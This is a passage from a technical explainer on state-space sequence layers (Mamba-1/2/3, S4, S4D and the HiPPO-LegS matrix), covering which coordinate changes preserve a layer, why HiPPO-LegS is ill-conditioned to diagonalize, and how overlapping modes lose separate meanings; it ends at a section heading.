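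Unrolling the recurrence from an empty state shows why M has no effect. The output at step t is a sum of the inputs xₛ up to that step, each multiplied by the decay accumulated since step s and by the inner product of Bₛ and Cₜ. M cancels in every inner product. If B and C were constant, all these inner products would be equal, and each channel would behave like a single leaky integrator. In a channel with 128 states, 127 would then be redundant. The extra coordinates are useful only because Bₜ and Cₜ point in different directions at different steps.

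As in other state-space layers, the output nonlinearity acts on yₜ and does not single out any of these n coordinates. Mamba-2's gate and normalization distinguish the P channels, and therefore the rows of Hₜ, but not its columns.

### The nonlinearity on Bₜ and Cₜ

Mamba-2's recurrence has the same form in any coordinates, but the way the layer computes Bₜ and Cₜ depends on the coordinates. The layer projects the current token's representation, applies a separate short filter over recent tokens to each entry, and passes each entry through SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). SiLU turns 1 into 0.73 and −1 into −0.27, and its output never falls below −0.28.

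Suppose that two entries of Bₜ are 1 and −1 before SiLU. Applying SiLU and then rotating clockwise by 45 degrees gives (0.33, −0.71), while rotating first and then applying SiLU gives (0, −0.28). Changing the projection weights therefore cannot reproduce a rotation applied after SiLU. It cannot reproduce a sign reversal or a rescaling either. Doubling the input from 1 to 2, for example, gives SiLU(2) = 1.76, while doubling the output gives 2 × SiLU(1) = 1.46. The weights can only absorb a change of coordinates that reorders the entries.

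Shang and colleagues could not fold their rotation into the projection weights because of the filter and SiLU, so they multiply Bₜ and Cₜ by an extra matrix at every step. Without truncation, this leaves the layer's function unchanged, but the layer can no longer be stored in Mamba-2's original parameter format.

SiLU may also lead training to align features with native coordinates. It lets each entry of Bₜ become strongly positive but only slightly negative, like the activation of an ordinary neuron. A feature that is usually absent but sometimes strongly present is better represented by one such entry than by a mixture of several.

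However, the design does not depend on SiLU. In an ablation, Dao and Gu measured a perplexity (a measure of prediction error on text) of 11.66 with SiLU and 11.58 without it. They kept it to follow Mamba-1 and suggested that removing it might be simpler. *2Mamba2Furious* (2026), a study of which parts of Mamba-2 matter, found that adding SiLU slightly raised the training loss and slightly lowered the test loss, and left it out. The short filter made a much larger difference than SiLU.

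Removing SiLU lets the weights absorb any rescaling, but they can absorb a rotation only among coordinates with identical filters. If the filter is also removed, Bₜ and Cₜ are plain projections, and the weights can absorb any invertible M.

Dao and Gu also tried layer normalization in place of SiLU. Perplexity fell from 11.67 to 11.50 in models with about 130 million parameters but rose from 8.58 to 8.61 in models with about 380 million. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation. Without learned weights for individual entries, it commutes with every rotation that leaves the direction (1, 1, …, 1) unchanged. Two designs with almost the same perplexity can thus differ greatly in how much freedom they leave to change coordinates.

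### Mamba-3 and the comparison

Mamba-3 divides the state of a head into pairs of coordinates. At each step it shrinks all pairs by the same factor and rotates each pair by its own angle, which depends on the input. A fixed T generally cannot mix pairs that rotate by different angles, but it can rotate each pair and scale both of its coordinates by the same factor, because rotations of a plane commute. For a head with n real coordinates, this leaves at most n degrees of freedom in T, two for each pair.

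Each write to the state combines the current input with the previous one, and the same T acts on both. The version that Rochau classifies has no short filter on Bₜ and Cₜ. Any nonlinearity that acts separately on each entry of Bₜ and Cₜ would further reduce the freedom to change coordinates, as SiLU does in Mamba-2.

| Layer | Changes of coordinates that keep the stored form | What rules out the others |
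|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted A | Every invertible T | Nothing |
| S4 | A family with 3n − 1 degrees of freedom | A is diagonal minus rank one |
| S4D, S5, LRU | Reordering, one complex scale factor per mode | A is diagonal |
| DSS | Reordering | A is diagonal and B is fixed |
| Mamba-1 | Reordering, one real scale factor per coordinate, the same in all channels | A is diagonal, and channels share Bₜ and Cₜ |
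| Mamba-2 | Reordering | The filter and SiLU on Bₜ and Cₜ |
| Mamba-2 without filter or SiLU | Every invertible M, the same in all heads that share Bₜ and Cₜ | Heads share Bₜ and Cₜ |
| Mamba-3 | At most reordering of pairs, and one rotation and one scale factor per pair | Pairs rotate by different angles |

The rows for diagonal layers assume that no two modes always have the same decay factor. In Mamba-1, it is enough that the decay factors of each pair sometimes differ in at least one channel, because all channels must use the same T.

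### What the optimizer adds

Even a T that preserves both the function and the stored form may change how the layer learns. Plain gradient descent updates B by −ηg, where g is the gradient and η the learning rate. In new coordinates B′ = TB, the gradient becomes (T⁻¹)ᵀg. Translated back to the original coordinates, the update is

−η(TᵀT)⁻¹g.

This equals −ηg for every gradient only if TᵀT = I, so T must be a rotation or a reflection. A and C lead to the same condition. Plain gradient descent therefore follows the same course in coordinate systems that differ by a rotation or a reflection, but other changes of coordinates alter the course of training.

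Adam's updates are not equivalent even when two sets of coordinates differ only by a rotation, because Adam normalizes each parameter's update separately. At the first step, every parameter with a nonzero gradient moves by about η. If the gradients for two entries of B are 3 and 1, Adam changes the entries by (−η, −η). After a clockwise rotation by 45 degrees, the gradients are 2.83 and −1.41, and Adam's update is (−η, η), which is (−1.41η, 0) in the original coordinates. Two layers that start out computing the same function therefore differ after one step. Adam's updates stay equivalent only when the change of coordinates reorders the coordinates or flips their signs.

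Adam can therefore favour a state-space layer's native coordinates, as Elhage and colleagues suspected it does in transformers, but the calculation does not show that the effect is strong enough to make those coordinates meaningful. In Mamba-2, alignment with the native coordinates could come from either Adam or SiLU. To separate the two effects, one could train the version without the filter or SiLU once with Adam and once with plain gradient descent, and check whether features align with the native coordinates in each case.

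In diagonal layers, no rotation can mix the modes, but each complex mode still has a free phase. When the real and imaginary parts of its weights are separate parameters, Adam treats them like the two entries of B in the example, so the starting phase affects training.

The optimizer also influences the scale of each mode. Consider a real mode with input weight b and output weight c, whose effect depends only on the product bc. Suppose training starts from b = 1 and c = 0 and must reach bc = 6. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps b² − c² constant and ends at b = 2.55 and c = 2.35. An idealized Adam that moves both weights at the same speed keeps b − c constant instead and ends at b = 3 and c = 2, which gives the same output with an 18% larger state.

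### Coordinates that move with the input

So far T has been the same at every step. Kalman's theorem for systems that vary with time also allows T to vary, and in a selective layer it can depend on all the inputs received so far. If the new state at step t is Tₜ times the old one, the transition Aₜ becomes

TₜAₜTₜ₋₁⁻¹.

Rochau points out that if all the transitions are invertible, choosing Tₜ = (AₜAₜ₋₁ ⋯ A₀)⁻¹ turns every transition into the identity matrix, even when the transitions have no common eigenvectors. The write and read vectors then do everything the transitions did before.

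In a mode that loses half its content at every step, a unit pulse at step 0 leaves the values 1, 0.5, 0.25, … . With Tₜ = 2ᵗ, the new coordinate stays at 1. An input at step t enters with weight 2ᵗ, and the readout multiplies the state by 2⁻ᵗ, so the output is unchanged. It is therefore true only relative to a fixed T that the mode loses half its content per step.

The advantage of fixed coordinates is that Bₜ and Cₜ still depend on the same few recent tokens, whereas Rochau's construction generally makes them depend on the entire preceding input. But restricting the dependence to a few recent tokens does not make the decay at each step unique, because a Tₜ that depends only on the current token changes individual decay factors, and the new factors depend on at most one additional token.

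Slow forgetting is more robust to changes of coordinates. For diagonal transitions, Rochau shows that if the scale factors in Tₜ stay within fixed limits, the decay over any interval, however long, changes by a limited factor. If each scale factor stays between 0.5 and 2, for example, the decay can change by a factor of at most 4. A mode that keeps 90% of its content per step retains 0.003% after 100 steps, and the new coordinates could raise this to at most 0.011%, which is equivalent to about 13 fewer steps of forgetting. Researchers can therefore compare modes that last 10 steps with modes that last 1,000 without choosing exact coordinates, as long as they exclude changes of scale that grow without limit.

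Mamba-3 uses moving coordinates in practice. Its GPU code accumulates the rotation angles and applies them to the write and read vectors instead of rotating the state at each step. The recurrence then has a single decay factor per head, as in Mamba-2. If the accumulated angle is 90 degrees, a pair of state values that would be (1, 0) with the state rotated at each step is (0, −1) in the code. A researcher who inspects individual state values has to know which coordinates they are in, and the angle between the two coordinate systems depends on every earlier token. The length of a pair is the same in both.

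Computers can handle accumulated rotations easily because a rotation never changes the size of a number. Accumulated decay is harder to undo because the factor that reverses it keeps growing. For the mode that halves at every step, this factor is 2ᵗ, which exceeds the largest single-precision number at step 128. The fast algorithm for Mamba-2 also rescales this way, but it processes the sequence in chunks and restarts the accumulation in each one.

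## Why can HiPPO-LegS not be diagonalized in practice?

S4 stores its state matrix as a diagonal matrix minus a rank-one matrix because HiPPO-LegS, the matrix its training starts from, cannot usefully be made diagonal. With N states, HiPPO-LegS has N distinct poles, −1, −2, …, −N, so a diagonal form exists. But with 64 states, the change of coordinates that produces it has a condition number above 10⁴⁶, which is too large for double-precision arithmetic, with its roughly 16 digits.

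### The matrix and what its state stores

With the coordinates numbered from 0, the matrices are

Aₙₖ = −√((2n + 1)(2k + 1)) for n > k,  Aₙₙ = −(n + 1),  Aₙₖ = 0 for n < k,  Bₙ = √(2n + 1).

For three states this gives A = [−1 0 0; −√3 −2 0; −√5 −√15 −3] and B = [1; √3; √5].

The state is a compressed record of the input's history. To see how, replace the age τ of each past input by q = e^(−τ), which is 1 for the present and approaches 0 for the distant past. Gu, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *How to Train Your HiPPO*, proved that coordinate n weights an input of age τ by

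√(2n + 1) · q · Pₙ(2q − 1),

where Pₙ is the Legendre polynomial of degree n. Coordinate 0 is an exponentially weighted average of the past. Coordinate 1 has the weight √3 · q(2q − 1), so it compares inputs younger than 0.69 time units with older ones, and higher coordinates add finer detail.

The functions √(2n + 1)Pₙ(2q − 1) are orthonormal when each age counts with weight e^(−τ). That makes the coordinates the coefficients of an expansion, and the history can be approximately recovered from them:

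u(t − τ) ≈ Σ xₙ √(2n + 1) Pₙ(2q − 1).

The original HiPPO system divided both A and B by the elapsed time t, so it stored everything since the start on a scale that stretched as time passed. S4 dropped the division, which worked well, but Gu and colleagues write that the resulting system had no known mathematical interpretation before their proof. In the S4 paper, Gu and colleagues report that replacing a random A with the HiPPO matrix in an earlier layer raised accuracy on handwritten digits read pixel by pixel from 60% to 98%.

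One identity explains much of what follows. In the sum A + Aᵀ + BBᵀ, the off-diagonal entries cancel, and each diagonal entry is −2(n + 1) + (2n + 1) = −1. Therefore

A + Aᵀ + BBᵀ = −I.

### Two states by hand

A is lower triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries and don't need to be computed numerically. The triangular shape also means that each coordinate depends only on the input, itself and lower-numbered coordinates, so adding a 65th state leaves the first 64 unchanged.

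With two states, the HiPPO-LegS matrix is A = [−1 0; −√3 −2], which has the same poles as the two tanks. The tanks can therefore be described in Legendre coordinates, with B = [1; √3] and C = [1/2 −1/(2√3)]. Coordinate 0 is the content of the first tank, and coordinate 1 is √3 times the rate of change of the second tank's content. One second after a pulse, the state is (0.368, −0.168) and the output is 0.233, as before.

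The eigenvectors of this A are (1, −√3) and (0, 1), which lie along lines 30 degrees apart. If both are scaled to length 1, the matrix with these eigenvectors as columns has condition number 2 + √3, or about 3.7, so diagonalizing the two-state system is harmless.

The difficulty comes from how fast this number grows. In Lemma 3.2 of the S4 paper, Gu and colleagues give the eigenvectors for any N. Apart from signs and a rescaling of the coordinates, the eigenvector matrix V has the binomial coefficients

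Vᵢⱼ = (i + j)! / ((i − j)! (2j)!)

on and below the diagonal. Its first four rows are 1; 1, 1; 1, 3, 1; and 1, 6, 5, 1. They prove by induction that the columns are eigenvectors, and estimate that the entries reach about 2^(4N/3). For 64 states this is 5 × 10²⁵. Calculating the entries directly gives a largest value of 1.8 × 10²⁵, so the estimate is close.

Diagonalization is practical only if some choice of scales for the modes makes the condition number acceptable. Large entries alone do not rule this out, because their size depends on those scales.

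### Orthogonal polynomials and powers

The impulse responses show why HiPPO-LegS cannot be diagonalized in practice. After a unit pulse at time 0, the modes are q, q², q³, …, qᴺ, where q = e^(−t) and every mode has an input weight of 1. The Legendre coordinates are q times a polynomial in q, up to the factor √(2n + 1). Converting between the two sets of coordinates therefore means writing Legendre polynomials as sums of powers, which requires large coefficients with alternating signs.

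| Degree n | Pₙ(2q − 1) | Sum of absolute coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2q − 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 6q² − 6q + 1 | 13 |
| 3 | 20q³ − 30q² + 12q − 1 | 63 |
| 4 | 70q⁴ − 140q³ + 90q² − 20q + 1 | 321 |
| 63 | 64 terms | about 1.2 × 10⁴⁷ |

For q between 0 and 1, each of these polynomials stays between −1 and 1, so its large terms must nearly cancel. At degree 4, the coefficients are as large as 140. At degree 63, the terms must cancel to about 47 digits. The same effect appeared in the two tanks with nearly equal leaks, whose modes started at 100 and −100 to produce an output below 0.4. The tanks had two poles that nearly coincided. Neighbouring poles here are a full unit apart, but the terms still cancel because there are many poles and high powers of q have similar shapes.

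In the HiPPO paper, Gu and colleagues state the related result that no system with the diagonal state matrix diag(−1, −2, …) stores its history in an orthogonal basis of this kind. Orthogonality requires the product of two impulse responses, divided by some positive weight, to integrate to zero. Here both responses are decaying exponentials, whose product never changes sign, so the integral cannot be zero for any such weight.

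The same polynomials give a lower limit on the condition number. Take the mode with pole −(k + 1), and let v be its eigenvector and w the row that reads the mode out of the Legendre state, scaled so that wv = 1. The product of their lengths measures how strongly a small change in A can move this pole. It stays the same when v is stretched, because w shrinks to match. The entries of v are the coefficients of qᵏ in the Legendre expansions, while w holds the Legendre coefficients of the single power qᵏ and has length 1/√(2k + 1). A direct calculation gives the product as

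(N + k)! / ((2k + 1) (k!)² (N − 1 − k)!).

For two states, the eigenvalue condition number is 2 at both poles. For 64 states, its largest value is about 1.7 × 10⁴⁶, at the pole −46. The condition number of the eigenvector matrix V is at least as large as this maximum, however the eigenvectors are scaled. The maximum passes 10¹⁶, the limit of double precision, at 24 states.

A theorem that a matrix is diagonalizable can therefore be true but of no practical use. *Efficient State Space Model via Fast Tensor Convolution and Block Diagonalization* (Liang and Li, 2024) bases its layer on the lemma that a matrix with N real and distinct eigenvalues has an equivalent diagonal system. HiPPO-LegS satisfies this condition, but the lemma doesn't address conditioning, and with 64 states the conversion can't be carried out in any standard number format.

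Using the characteristic polynomial instead of eigenvectors does not help either. A fast algorithm proposed for the layer that preceded S4 did this, and Gu and colleagues show that it fails for a similar reason. With a small step size, the discrete transition matrix is close to the identity, whose characteristic polynomial is (1 − x)ᴺ. For 64 states, the polynomial's coefficients reach 1.8 × 10¹⁸. The algorithm also needs the power series of the polynomial's reciprocal, whose coefficients reach 6 × 10³⁶ for a sequence of only 64 steps.

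### What the Gramians show

The controllability Gramian, which is the covariance of the state under white noise, gives a second view of the same problem. For modes with input weights of 1, its entries are

∫ e^(−jt) e^(−kt) dt = 1/(j + k),  with j and k running from 1 to N.

This is a close relative of the Hilbert matrix, with entries 1/(j + k − 1), a standard example of an exponentially ill-conditioned matrix. In Legendre coordinates, the Gramian is instead tridiagonal, with 1/2 everywhere on the diagonal and

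(n + 1) / (2√((2n + 1)(2n + 3)))

linking coordinates n and n + 1. All other entries are zero, so under white noise each Legendre coordinate is correlated only with its immediate neighbours, while every pair of modes is correlated.

For two states, these matrices are [1/2 1/3; 1/3 1/4] and [0.5 0.289; 0.289 0.5], with condition numbers 38 and 3.7. Rescaling the modes to equal variance lowers the first condition number only to 34, so unequal scales are not the main cause.

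As the number of states N grows, the modal Gramian quickly becomes much worse conditioned than the Legendre Gramian. The condition number of the Legendre Gramian grows like 0.69N², because its eigenvalues are the points of Gauss–Legendre quadrature, an integration rule, and the smallest of these shrinks like 1/N². With 64 states, the condition number is about 2,900 for the Legendre Gramian and about 10⁹⁶ for the modal one. White noise therefore moves the Legendre state appreciably in all 64 directions, but it moves the modal state so little in some directions that the movement is indistinguishable from zero in double precision.

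### S4's rank-one correction

The difficulty of diagonalizing A would not matter if the layer only had to run one step at a time, because A is triangular with a simple pattern and a running sum over the coordinates computes Ax in about N operations. Training is the bottleneck, because S4 needs the impulse response over the whole sequence. Computing it by repeatedly multiplying by the transition matrix, treated as a general matrix, takes on the order of N²L operations for a sequence of length L.

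The identity A + Aᵀ + BBᵀ = −I offers a way out. Every matrix is the sum of its symmetric part (A + Aᵀ)/2 and its skew-symmetric part K = (A − Aᵀ)/2. By the identity, the symmetric part is −½I − ½BBᵀ, so

A = (K − ½I) − ½BBᵀ.

The matrix in brackets is normal, so a unitary change of coordinates, which has condition number 1, makes it diagonal. Its eigenvalues all have real part −½, since the eigenvalues of a real skew-symmetric matrix are imaginary. The other term has rank one, so in the new coordinates A becomes a diagonal matrix minus a rank-one matrix, which is the form S4 stores. Gu and colleagues prove that the other HiPPO matrices split in a similar way, with a correction of rank one or two.

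For two states, the normal part is [−0.5 0.866; −0.866 −0.5], with eigenvalues −0.5 ± 0.866i. Subtracting ½BBᵀ = [0.5 0.866; 0.866 1.5] gives back the original matrix, [−1 0; −1.732 −2]. The stored diagonal entries do not include the original poles, −1 and −2. It is therefore wrong to read the diagonal of an S4 layer as a list of decay rates, because the poles also depend on the rank-one term.

Powers of such a matrix are still hard to compute, so S4 avoids them. It treats the impulse-response coefficients as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates that polynomial at L equally spaced points on the unit circle. This turns a sum of powers of the transition matrix into a matrix inverse at each point. The Woodbury identity, a formula for the inverse of a matrix after a low-rank change, removes the rank-one term. This leaves sums with terms of the form 1/(ω − λ), for which fast, stable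 methods exist. An inverse Fourier transform then recovers the impulse response. The work grows roughly like N + L, apart from logarithmic factors.

S4's solution therefore keeps HiPPO-LegS intact. It gives up a fully diagonal A, and with it a state whose coordinates evolve independently.

### S4D's truncation

Gupta and colleagues found that deleting the rank-one term works almost as well. This is surprising because the term isn't small. Its only nonzero eigenvalue is N²/2, or 2,048 for 64 states, and deleting the term moves every pole. In the S4D paper, Gu and colleagues explain the success with a theorem that if one also halves B, the impulse responses of the truncated system approach those of the original as N goes to infinity.

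Their argument uses the state's ability to reconstruct its own input. At age zero, q = 1 and every Pₙ(1) is 1, so the reconstruction formula gives

u(t) ≈ Σ √(2n + 1) xₙ = Bᵀx.

The rank-one term contributes −½B(Bᵀx) to the rate of change of the state. If Bᵀx is close to u, this is close to −½Bu, and it cancels half of the input term Bu. The equation ẋ = Ax + Bu then becomes approximately

ẋ = (K − ½I)x + ½Bu.

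For a constant input of 1, the approximation is exact at every N. Both systems settle at the state (1, 0, 0, …), for which Bᵀx = 1.

How good it is for other inputs depends on how quickly they vary. The error of the reconstruction, u − Bᵀx, has the transfer function

F(s) = 1 − Bᵀ(sI − A)⁻¹B = det(sI − A − BBᵀ) / det(sI − A).

By the identity, A + BBᵀ equals −I − Aᵀ, whose eigenvalues are 0, 1, …, N − 1. Hence

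F(s) = s(s − 1)⋯(s − N + 1) / ((s + 1)(s + 2)⋯(s + N)).

For a sine wave of frequency ω, s = iω. The factors iω − j and iω + j have the same magnitude, so they cancel in |F|, which leaves |F| = ω/√(ω² + N²). With 64 states, the reconstruction error is 1.6% at ω = 1 and 71% at ω = 64. At much higher frequencies, the state reconstructs almost nothing of the present input.

Substituting F into the truncated equation shows that truncation multiplies the frequency response of every Legendre coordinate by the same factor, 1/(1 + F). This factor is close to 1 for slow inputs, but for fast inputs |F| is close to 1, and the factor becomes very large wherever F comes near −1.

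Yu, Nigmetov and colleagues (2023), in *Robustifying State-space Models for Long Sequences via Approximate Diagonalization*, found the same denominator and plotted the resulting spikes. (They print B with an extra factor of 1/√2 that does not fit their split of A; the identity above corrects the constants.) The last spike lies near ω = N²/π. With 64 states, this is about 1,300, where coordinate 0 responds with an amplitude of 0.0008 in the original system and 0.64 in the truncated one. As N grows, the height of the last spike approaches 2/π rather than 0, because the original response falls like 1/N² while the factor 1/(1 + F) grows like N².

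Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed, sufficiently smooth input, the difference between the two systems' outputs falls at least as fast as 1/N. But for every N, some input, such as a sine wave at the frequency of the last spike, produces a large difference. For a unit impulse, the outputs do not converge at all. Yu and colleagues also report that on an image task, trained S4D and S5 models are very sensitive to added waves of certain frequencies, so the spikes can affect whole networks.

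The frequencies of the truncated poles, which set the positions of the spikes, solve F(s) = −1. Gu and colleagues conjectured from numerical evidence that the highest frequency approaches N²/π plus about 0.52. Solving the equation gives N²/π − π/6, so their constant has the right size but the wrong sign. For three states, the exact highest frequency is 2.40, and the formula gives 2.34 with a minus sign and 3.39 with a plus sign.

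We can also use this growth with N² to quantify the aliasing problem that Bonassi and colleagues raised. With 64 states, the fastest mode stays below the limit π/Δ only if the step size Δ is under 0.0024. S4's standard initialization draws Δ log-uniformly between 0.001 and 0.1, so about four fifths of the systems start with at least one mode above the limit.

Truncation costs little accuracy on most tasks. Here S4D starts from the truncated HiPPO-LegS matrix.

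| Test | S4 | S4D |
|---|---|---|
| Images, A and B frozen | 86.2% | 84.8% |
| Images, A and B trained | 86.3% | 85.6% |
| Speech, A and B frozen | 85.3% | 77.2% |
| Speech, A and B trained | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Path-X | 96.4% | 92.0% |
| Long Range Arena average | 86.1% | 84.9% |

On speech, training the matrices closed most of the gap, although S4 still performed slightly better. The initial approximation therefore matters less once the optimizer can adjust the poles.

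Gu and colleagues also tested the poles of HiPPO-LegS without its coordinates. They started a diagonal layer with the poles −1, −2, …, −N, exactly those of the original matrix. Its accuracy was 5.5 points lower on images and 10.2 points lower on speech than that of S4D-Inv, a diagonal initialization that approximates the poles of the truncated HiPPO-LegS with a simple formula. In principle, this layer can produce the same outputs as one that starts from HiPPO-LegS, but it would need output weights as large as the coefficients in the table of polynomials, and layers start training with output weights of around 1.

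Deleting the rank-one term does not work for every matrix. When Gu and colleagues deleted it from a related matrix based on Fourier functions, the remaining poles had real part 0, so the impulse responses oscillated without decaying, and the layer performed poorly. Adding a random rank-one term to HiPPO-LegS also changed the impulse responses drastically. The deletion works for HiPPO-LegS because the deleted term is built from B and so acts on the state's estimate of the input.

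### Perturbing before diagonalizing

Yu and colleagues took a third approach, "perturb-then-diagonalize", in which they add a small matrix E to A and diagonalize the sum. For a suitable E, the eigenvectors of A + E are far better conditioned than those of A, so the diagonal system reproduces A + E almost exactly.

For the two identical tanks in series, changing the zero in the Jordan block [−1 1; 0 −1] to 0.0001 makes the matrix diagonalizable, with an eigenvector matrix whose condition number is 100. The product VΛV⁻¹ is within 0.0001 of the original matrix, so the system's behaviour hardly changes.

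A larger perturbation E improves the conditioning but moves the system further from HiPPO-LegS. Yu and colleagues balance the two by solving an optimization problem to choose E. They accept that the computed eigenvalues and eigenvectors may be very different from the true ones, and require only that the product of the factors stay close to A. This is enough for running a network, but it complicates interpreting a mode, because the mode's decay rate and direction partly reflect the choice of E.

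Unlike the truncated systems, the perturbed ones approximate HiPPO-LegS uniformly over inputs, and they resist the added waves that disturb S4D and S5. The perturbation improves robustness more than accuracy. On the Long Range Arena, the perturbed version of S5 averaged 87.6%, compared with the 87.5% that Parnichkun and colleagues list for S5 itself, and Yu and colleagues call the two models comparable.

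These results date from 2021 to 2023, when starting from HiPPO seemed essential for long sequences. The LRU then dropped HiPPO. Bonassi and colleagues describe how its poles start at random positions in a ring inside the unit circle. The layer is diagonal from the start, so it needs no diagonalization, and its state has no Legendre interpretation to preserve.

### The Bauer–Fike bound at 64 states

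The size of the condition number also determines how much one can conclude from a standard theorem about perturbed eigenvalues. If M = VΛV⁻¹, the Bauer–Fike theorem says that every eigenvalue of M + E lies within

κ(V) · ‖E‖

of some eigenvalue of M. Here κ(V) is the condition number of V, and ‖E‖ is the largest factor by which E stretches any vector.

In *TensorSSM*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply this theorem to HiPPO-LegS. Their layer compresses large data tables, and at each step it adds to A a rank-one matrix that depends on the input. They note that κ(V) is finite because the eigenvalues are distinct, and conclude that the system stays stable and keeps its range of time constants as long as the added matrix has a size below 1/(2κ(V)), which keeps every eigenvalue within ½ of its old position.

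The proof is valid, but a finite value can still be as large as 10⁴⁶. The next table uses the lower bound on κ(V) derived above, so the true thresholds are even smaller than those listed.

| States | κ(V) is at least | The theorem covers perturbations below, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 160 | 0.003 |
| 8 | 20,000 | 0.00003 |
| 10 | 520,000 | 0.000001 |
| 24 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 64 | 1.7 × 10⁴⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁷ |

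*TensorSSM* uses 5, 8 or 10 states in its experiments. Even at these sizes, the added matrix would have to stay extremely small, and the layer's equations put no such limit on its learned vectors. At 64 states, the theorem is not useful, because storing A in double precision changes some of its entries by about 10⁻¹⁵, more than 10³¹ times the permitted perturbation.

With 10 states, changing the zero in the top right corner of A to 10⁻⁷ moves the pole at −7 by about 0.026, 260,000 times the change in the entry, so the problem is not just an artefact of a pessimistic bound. The sensitivity grows by a factor of almost six with each added state.

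A + E stays stable under much larger perturbations E than the bound suggests. This follows from the identity at the start of this section, without using the eigenvectors of A. Let λ be an eigenvalue of A + E with a unit eigenvector v. The real part of λ equals the real part of v*(A + E)v. Because (A + Aᵀ)/2 = −½I − ½BBᵀ, A contributes at most −½ to this real part, and E adds at most ‖E‖. Therefore, whether there are 5 states or 64, every eigenvalue of A + E has a negative real part whenever ‖E‖ is below ½.

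Zhang and colleagues could thus replace their threshold for stability with ½ at every state size. The argument does not support their other claim, that each mode keeps roughly its old time constant, because it limits only how far to the right the poles can move. A perturbation of size 0.1 leaves a 64-state system stable, but it can change the individual decay rates almost completely.

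## When do overlapping modes stop having separate meanings?

Storing A as a diagonal matrix doesn't by itself make the modes distinct. If the poles are −1, −2, …, −64, the layer has the same 64 decays as HiPPO-LegS, and their shapes are still nearly alike. The condition number of the eigenvector matrix doesn't reflect this similarity because it depends only on A. The eigenvectors of a diagonal A are the coordinate axes, so the eigenvector matrix is the identity and its condition number is 1, whatever the poles are. But when one input drives all the modes, their similar shapes make them correlated.

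### How to measure overlap

A mode with pole λᵢ and input weight bᵢ holds a weighted sum of inputs of every age τ:

xᵢ(t) = bᵢ ∫ e^(λᵢτ) u(t − τ) dτ.

If the input is white noise of unit intensity, inputs of different ages are uncorrelated, so only equal ages contribute to the average product of two modes:

E[xᵢxⱼ*] = bᵢbⱼ* ∫ e^((λᵢ + λⱼ*)τ) dτ = −bᵢbⱼ*/(λᵢ + λⱼ*).

Setting j = i gives the variance |bᵢ|²/(−2 Re λᵢ). Dividing the covariance by the square roots of the two variances removes the weights, apart from a phase, and leaves a correlation of magnitude

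2√(Re λᵢ · Re λⱼ) / |λᵢ + λⱼ*|.

This overlap lies between 0 and 1, and rescaling the modes does not change it. It is also the cosine of the angle between the two impulse responses. In discrete time the formula becomes √((1 − |λᵢ|²)(1 − |λⱼ|²)) / |1 − λᵢλⱼ*|.

The share of a mode's variance that the other mode cannot linearly predict is one minus the square of the overlap, which simplifies to |λᵢ − λⱼ|²/|λᵢ + λⱼ*|².

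| Poles | Overlap | Share not predictable from the other mode |
|---|---|---|
| −1 and −2 | 0.943 | 11% |
| −15 and −16 | 0.9995 | 0.1% |
| −½ + πni, neighbouring n | 0.30 | 91% |

For real decays, only the ratio of the rates matters. Rates of 1 and 2 are one unit apart, as are rates of 15 and 16, but 2 is twice 1, while 16 is only 7% more than 15.

### S4D-Real and S4D-Lin

Diagonal layers already use both sets of poles as starting points. S4D-Real uses −1, −2, …, −N, the poles of HiPPO-LegS, and S4D-Lin uses −½ + πni. *Mamba* (2023), which introduced Mamba-1, uses real poles and the S4D-Real initialization by default. With its usual 16 states per channel, the poles start at −1, −2, …, −16.

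Comparing modes in pairs understates their overlap, because a mode may be predictable from all the others together even when no single one predicts it well. The unpredictable share of its variance is the product of |λᵢ − λⱼ|²/|λᵢ + λⱼ*|² over all the other modes j. For the 16 poles of S4D-Real and a constant input weight for each mode, this share is smallest at the pole −11. The part of that mode that the other 15 cannot reproduce has a standard deviation of 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ times the mode's own. Single precision rounds numbers with a relative error of up to 6 × 10⁻⁸, so this part is lost in rounding, as is the corresponding part of every other mode except the four slowest.

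In S4D-Lin, by contrast, at least 72% of each mode's variance is not shared with the other modes, however many there are. *Mamba* gives the S4D-Lin formula as −½ + ni, omitting the π that appears in both the formula and the code of Gu and colleagues. Without the π, neighbouring modes would have an overlap of 0.71, and the guaranteed unshared variance would fall to 7%.

Gu and colleagues crowded the frequencies in S4D-Lin together by multiplying the imaginary parts by 0.01. This raises the overlap between neighbours to 0.9995, and accuracy on images read pixel by pixel fell from 85.1% to 77.9%. Multiplying the imaginary parts by 100 instead reduces the overlap to 0.003 but lowered accuracy by about as much, so low overlap is not enough for a good initialization. At that scale, many modes oscillate faster than the layer's time steps can represent.

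On text, overlap seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. *Mamba* compares language-modelling results within the same architecture. With constant matrices, S4D-Real reached a perplexity of 10.56, against 10.54 for S4D-Lin. With selective layers, S4D-Real did better, at 8.71 against 9.16.

### Where the white-noise numbers stop applying

A slowly varying input makes the modes more correlated. With the drifting input from the discussion of balanced coordinates, which has a correlation time of 10 seconds, the correlation between the tanks' two modes rises from 0.943 to 0.993. For the S4D-Lin modes with n = 0 and n = 1, it rises from 0.30 to 0.85 because both mostly follow the same slow drift. Training moves the poles, so their initial values do not determine the overlap in a trained network. Anyone with a trained network can measure the correlations by running data through it.

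For Mamba, the overlap formula needs another factor, because each coordinate has its own input weight in Bₜ, which changes from token to token. If the step size is constant and the signal being written is white noise independent of these weights, the factor is the average product of the two coordinates' input weights divided by the geometric mean of their average squares. When this factor is 0.5, the overlap between −15 and −16 is only about 0.5. When the two weights are unrelated and average zero, the overlap is zero. In a real Mamba layer, the weights and the signal come from the same tokens, so the formula is only a rough guide.

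Two ablations suggest that Mamba's coordinates stay distinct in large part because these weights change. Increasing the number of states per channel from 1 to 16 lowered perplexity from 9.73 to 8.71 with input-dependent B and C, but only from 9.88 to 9.81 with constant B and C. *Mamba* also reports a perplexity of 8.85, close to the default's 8.71, for a model in which every pole started at −½. If B and C were constant, all but one of that model's 16 states per channel would start out redundant, as with Mamba-2's shared decay.

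### Cancellation and ablation

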